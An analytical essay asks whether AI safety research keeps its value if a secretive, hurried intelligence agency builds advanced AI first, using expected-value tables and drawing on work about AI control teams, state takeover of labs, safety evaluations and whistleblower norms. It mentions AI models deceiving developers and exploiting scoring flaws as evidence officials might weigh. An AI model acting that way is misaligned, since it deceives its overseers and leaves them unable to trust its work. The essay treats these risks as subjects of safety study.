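The futility argument is strongest when the project that decides the outcome is secret, hurried and closed to advice. Suppose the NSA is a year away from finishing a transformative AI system. Its engineers believe China is close behind, so they skip any precaution that would delay them by even a week. No outsider knows about the project, and nobody inside it has time to read papers about less advanced models. A brilliant safety result from a university would then change nothing. People who wanted to reduce the danger would have done better to spend the previous ten years on politics, trying to prevent the project or slow the race with China.

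Some recent plans depend heavily on politics. *Introducing Plan A* describes a roadmap that Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project published in 2026. The roadmap starts with the United States on course for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, then imagines what could happen if the country had more foresight and determination. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) links political will to the time available for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone might provide one to three. Without either, a careful company could use its lead of two to nine months for safety work, while a small team at a careless company would have to work with whatever computing power it could get.

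Safety research still matters under these plans, because they buy time for it, and ten years would achieve little if nobody used them to make AI safer. The futility argument also applies to some political work. If outsiders can't influence a secret project, campaigners can't either once it is under way. They would have to act before it starts or persuade the officials who control its budget.

### A formula for the value of a result

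One way to test the argument is to estimate how much a safety result reduces the chance of disaster. For each developer that might be first, multiply

chance that it is first × chance that the result reaches it × chance that it then uses the result × cut in disaster risk if it does

and add up the answers. The two middle terms together are the result's uptake.

The 16% chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency is first comes from the 2025 workshop. The other numbers below are only illustrative. For simplicity, companies get the remaining 84%, although part of it belongs to civilian departments.

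| First developer | Chance of being first | Reach | Use | Cut in risk if used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 84% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 points | 0.76 points |
| Military or intelligence agency | 16% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 points | 0.05 points |

The total is about 0.81 percentage points, enough to lower a 20% risk of disaster to 19.2%. If an agency were certain to be first, the value would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32 points, about 60% less. That is a serious loss, but a substantial part of the value would remain. A typical paper would cut the risk by far less than two points, but the proportions would be the same.

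To get near zero, the agency has to be almost certain to be first and also almost certain to ignore outside work:

| Chance that an agency is first | Value if it uses a fifth of the results it sees | Value if it uses none |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.81 points | 0.76 points |
| 50% | 0.61 points | 0.45 points |
| 90% | 0.38 points | 0.09 points |
| 100% | 0.32 points | 0 |

Even if the agency would use nothing, the value falls by nine tenths only when its chance of being first reaches about 91%.

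Of the agency's inputs, use is the most likely to be close to zero. Reach is unlikely to be that low for published work, unless the work appears after the project has finished. The cut in risk could also be tiny, for instance if the method fails on very advanced models, but then it would probably be tiny for a company too. The cut might even be larger for a reckless agency, because there is more risk to remove. A method that removes a tenth of the risk cuts it by two percentage points if the risk is 20% and by four if it is 40%.

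The agencies that most need a method may be the least likely to use it, in which case multiplying averages overstates the research's value. Suppose half of all possible agency projects are careful. They use 40% of the results they see, but each result they use cuts their risk by only one point because they were already fairly safe. The other half are reckless and use nothing, although each result would have cut their risk by three points. Average use is still 0.2 and the average cut is still two points, but the true value is 0.16 points, half of what the formula gives.

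The futility argument's advice about where to put effort could be right even if research keeps some value. Suppose the same money spent on politics would cut the risk by 0.5 points whoever is first. In the example, research is better if an agency's chance of being first is below 69%. Above that, politics is better, although research still has well over a third of its original value. Someone who thinks an agency will probably be first could therefore reasonably move into politics without believing that research is useless.

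By contrast, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI arms races guessed that direct technical research, of the kind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, had a higher expected value than work on international cooperation. It did so even though it argued that governments had a decent chance of being first and that cooperation might therefore be important. It gave no calculation, but it shows that at least one writer took a government victory seriously without thinking it would make research futile.

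### Not knowing who will be first

In the example, 94% of the research's value comes from the case where a company is first. Someone who believes an agency would be secretive and stubborn can therefore still think the research is worthwhile, because an agency may not be first. Raising the agency's chance of being first to 40% would reduce the research's expected value to 0.67 points.

This reply is weaker if companies would have found the same result themselves. They employ many safety researchers and can experiment on better models than outsiders can. If a company would have made the discovery in time anyway in half of all cases, the outside result adds only half as much value when a company is first, and the total falls from 0.81 to 0.43 points. Making an agency certain to be first would then reduce the value by only a quarter, assuming the agency wouldn't have made the discovery itself.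 So the more outside research duplicates companies' work, the less it matters whether a company or an agency is first.

### What a state takes over with a model

An agency that takes over a company's project also gets its existing safety work. *Soft Nationalization* argues that the US government is unlikely to gather AI development into one Manhattan-style project, and that officials are more likely to extend their control gradually through many policies. The industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Under gradual control, the company's engineers would probably keep their jobs, along with their tests and monitoring tools.

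If an agency is certain to be first, the value of safety research could depend heavily on whether the agency takes command of a company or builds the system itself. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a company under agency command goes on using outside research as before. A result is worth 0.9 points in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so its expected value is 0.61 points, nearly double what it would be if the agency always built its own system.

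But the agency might undo some of this work by retraining the model, or lose the people who understand it. The agency is most likely to get the methods that the company adopted before the takeover. A method that outsiders publish a month later might not reach the project, which may by then be secret. Researchers who expect a gradual takeover therefore have a reason to get their methods into companies' ordinary practice soon, even if today's models aren't dangerous enough to need them.

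### Cheap methods for indifferent developers

An agency that cares little about safety might still use a safety method that requires almost no effort or resources. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be untrustworthy, describes a similar hypothetical situation at a company. The company is in a rush, and its leaders don't take seriously the possibility that their AI could turn against them, but ten employees do. Those employees might get 3% of the company's computing power, and they have so little influence that they can introduce only measures that are less trouble for the company than firing them would be.

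Their measures have to use few resources and must not make anyone else's work harder, or colleagues would get rid of them. A method can be complicated if the ten can handle all of the complexity themselves. The essay concludes that outsiders should develop such methods now, in a form that a team like this could import. It argues that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead.

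Several readers thought even this was too optimistic. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected. The exception he could imagine was checking records of the AI's actions afterward. He also thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic. Others warned that a company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about losing control of AI, or use AI to automate so much that a tiny trusted group could run the real project without telling the ten.

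That last possibility fairly describes an agency's secret project. An agency would also give the ten less freedom. The essay assumes a start-up culture in which staff can introduce measures without much permission, but an NSA engineer who put unapproved software on a classified network would be in serious trouble. Checking records is more promising, since agencies already do it to catch disloyal staff.

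Ease of use also affects which methods are worth developing. Suppose a simple method cuts the risk by only half a point, but is so easy that the agency has a 0.8 chance of using it. If the agency is first, the method is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 points, the same as the two-point method that the agency uses a fifth of the time. If a company is first, the two-point method is worth 0.9 points and the simple one at most 0.45. Someone who expects an agency to be first should therefore give more weight to how easy a method is to use, relative to how much it cuts the risk.

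*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reaches a similar conclusion about competitors. It summarises a rough plan for a responsible company that leads by one to twelve months. If the company finds a way to make AI do what people intend that takes few resources, it can share the method with its competitors, and they will use it. If the method takes a lot of resources, competitors who are racing hard will refuse it and probably lose control of their AI.

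Another option discussed in the plan is for the leader to stop competing and export its safety methods to whoever overtakes it. According to the plan, competitors might fail to implement what they receive, but this could be a self-serving argument for staying in the race. An AI company could likewise misuse the claim that agencies ignore outside research to justify continuing to compete.

### What officials come to believe

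Outside research might also influence whether officials order a hurried project at all. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to keep assessing how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, and to be willing to give up the race if the evidence is discouraging. It would be discouraging if developers kept failing to stop models from deceiving them or exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored, and encouraging if the remedies kept working as models grew.

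Outsiders can produce much of this evidence with ordinary models, years before a secret project begins. The project's engineers don't have to read it if the officials above them believe it. The evidence could also make every other safety result more valuable. If the agency in the example used 30% of the results it saw instead of 20%, the value of each one would rise from 0.32 to 0.48 points.

But officials can accept that AI is dangerous and still want to build it first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also repeats a friend's warning that publicity about an AI arms race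 might lead governments to start one sooner.

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd distinguishes between telling governments how powerful a controlled AGI would be and telling them how dangerous an uncontrolled one would be. An official who hears only about the power has a strong reason to hurry. Showing officials that a particular training method makes models deceptive is probably less likely to start a race than a general warning about superintelligence, because it gives them a specific problem to fix.

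### Safety work that makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build more powerful models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model more likely to do what its users want. This improves safety in some respects, but it also helped turn language models into successful products.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* predicts that states will take over the AI race and argues that they should publish their methods for making AI behave as intended. It claims that such methods only prevent a loss of control, so a state that shares them gives up no real advantage and makes its rivals safer. The essay acknowledges that this is not true of every method. On its spectrum, monitoring systems, tests and tools for looking inside a model are among the safer methods to publish, and human feedback is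 somewhere in the middle. For mixed methods, it suggests leaving out the details that would help build more capable models, even though this would make the results harder to reproduce.

The harm is greater if an agency uses the capability side of a mixed method and ignores the safety side. Suppose using the safety side would cut the risk by two points, while using the capability side would add some risk. Suppose also that companies and agencies would each have a 0.8 chance of using the capability side. With the earlier numbers, publishing would do more harm than good if the capability side added more than 1.25 points of risk at a company, or more than 0.5 points at an agency. People who expect an agency to be first should therefore be more careful about publishing mixed methods than people who expect a company to be.

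*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes other ways that research on making AI do what its developers intend can backfire. In a "dangerous valley", an improvement makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for everyone else. A "bad principal" is someone who wants to misuse a system and can do more harm if it obeys.

The bad principal is a particular worry with intelligence agencies. A model that faithfully follows orders would be less likely to escape the NSA's control, but it would also be more useful to the NSA's leaders if they wanted to spy on political opponents. The formula includes only disasters, so under it any increase in an agency's use of safety research counts as good. Someone who distrusts the agency enough might prefer it to have an unreliable model, at least while the model is too weak to cause a disaster by itself.

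Cappelen and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety research could be harmful whoever is first. They assume that AI will inevitably fail at some point, that a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let AI become more powerful before then. In the same way, good equipment would harm a climber who was certain to fall, because they would fall from higher up. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, and it would make the cut in risk in the formula negative for companies and agencies alike. But if safety research has a reasonable chance of preventing the failure or limiting the damage, it can easily be worth doing. Cappelen and Hawthorne consider several replies and call their argument surprisingly robust, but the assumption that AI will inevitably fail is very strong.

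### Which kinds of work would survive

| Kind of work | If a company is first | If an agency is first |
|---|---|---|
| Published technical methods | Useful | Useful if the agency's engineers can apply them without help |
| Methods that need close access to the model | Useful if the company lets researchers in | Little use unless the agency clears the researchers |
| Cleared work inside government | Little direct use | Potentially the most useful, if it is on the right project |
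| Standards and law | Useful if someone enforces them | Useful only if they cover secret projects |
| Norms for insiders who might warn | Useful, since staff can resign and speak | Rarely decisive, and costly for the insider |

An agency's engineers can't ask a paper's authors for help without revealing something, so a published method has to be complete. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends publishing the code, the training procedure and the tests so anyone can reproduce the result. Researchers could also try the method on several very different open models and report where it fails.

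Outsiders could also prepare what a government project would need in its first weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that many current tests measure abilities far below the level that would be catastrophic. She wants "limit evals", which would check, for example, whether a model could guide an amateur through every step of making and releasing a biological weapon. Such tests would be expensive, and it is still unclear which results should trigger a pause. She suggests the US government could speed up this research before it starts a project. A hurried agency is more likely to use a finished test with an agreed limit than to spend a year inventing one.

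Safety methods that depend on close access to a model have lower expected value if an agency is first, because it would have to give researchers security clearances before they could work on its model. Companies just behind the leader may be better placed to develop these methods, because their own models are similar. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that, when an irresponsible developer is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can import over reducing the risks of their own AI. If the leader were an agency, these companies would have to guess what its model was like, but they could guess better than a university.

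Unlike published research, cleared work inside government is useful mainly if the agency is first. Suppose a cleared specialist's method is certain to reach the agency, which has a 0.5 chance of using it, but nobody outside ever sees it. The method is worth a full point if the agency is first and nothing otherwise. If the agency has a 16% chance of being first, the method's expected value is 0.16 points, a fifth of the value of publishing. Cleared work becomes the better choice only when the agency's chance of being first is above about 57%.

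Even then, the specialist might be on the wrong project, or might mostly help the agency build its system. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka's similar worry that Anthropic's plan amounts to doing a lot of capabilities research to have "a seat at the table" later, and trusting that its people will be more careful than others. A researcher who joined an agency on the same reasoning would find it harder to show outsiders that the plan was working. But having nobody there who worries about losing control of the system could be worse, and *Ten people on the inside* says ten such people are much better than none.

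Standards and laws often leave out secret state projects. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* criticizes many pause proposals for the same omission, including the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. A pause that binds only companies could help an agency catch up. The essay accepts that agencies won't publish their safety methods voluntarily, but points out that they didn't volunteer for inspectors general or congressional oversight either. It proposes an authority on safety methods similar to NIST and international inspections modelled on nuclear inspections. It calls for laws to be passed before national security exemptions become too entrenched to remove.

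Some technical research could support such laws without the agency's cooperation. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* suggests using AI to search for covert projects and to improve the checks that states need for an agreement. For example, an AI inspector could examine a state's computers and report only whether the state was complying. The state would have to agree to this inspection, but it couldn't stop a rival from searching for its hidden data centers. The value of this work depends on whether other governments use it, so it could help even if the agency ignored all published safety research.

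### Insiders who might warn

Joshua Fox proposed a way for AI researchers to hinder a dangerous secret project from within. In *Snowdenizing UFAI*, written after Snowden's leaks, he suggested that they promise to fight unsafe AGI development however they could, whether through internal complaints, with outside allies or by telling the public. ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI, whose values would be bad for humanity.)

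Fox expected most of the benefit to come from distrust slowing the agency down, rather than from leaks. He thought that if managers knew many of the best researchers shared this norm, they would trust their staff less and work more slowly. He gave the example of a rule agencies adopted after Snowden that required two people to work together to open sensitive files. Stricter vetting would also delay recruitment and exclude some good candidates.

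One reader objected that a government project would prefer researchers who hadn't made the pledge. The pledge would then mainly reduce the number of people inside who cared about safety. In the formula, this would lower the chance that the agency used outside research. Fox answered that nobody had to sign anything, because a widely known view in the field would be enough. An agency that vets its staff could probably still identify people who held that view.

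Another reader doubted that managers had much to fear from leaks. About five million Americans held security clearances, and the reader could think of only ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in the previous two decades. The higher figure works out to one leak a year per five million people. At that rate, a three-year project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.06% chance of a leak. This estimate is surely too low for a dangerous AI project, since most people with clearances never see anything they would want to expose. But even if the project's staff were a hundred times more likely to leak, the chance would be only about 6%.

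A leak could also make matters worse. If the public learned that one superpower was building an unsafe AI, its rivals would learn too, and the government might speed up the project and hide it better. Careful projects would also be vulnerable to leaks. Instead of leaking, a researcher could quietly resign, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. He left the Manhattan Project after concluding that Germany was not going to build a bomb, but the work continued without him.

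Another reader suggested that people who would never have the skills to build AGI could promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing its dangers. This avoids the problem with hiring, because an agency couldn't use a list of donors to work out which of its engineers might speak.

Legal protection for these engineers is patchy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes extending the Whistleblower Protection Act to cover the use of internal dissent channels, but the act excludes employees of the NSA and the CIA. Separate rules protect those employees if they go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not if they go to a newspaper. She also discusses a law for government contractors that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer would find it hard to prove that AI poses such a danger, because experts disagree so much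 about the risks. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Letting staff stop the work might achieve more than letting them reveal it. At Toyota's factories, any production line worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any technician may briefly halt a training run applies the same principle, and requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit what a saboteur could do. An agency could accept this rule more easily than a leak, because the work would stay secret. But its leaders would probably have to agree to the rule before they were in a hurry.
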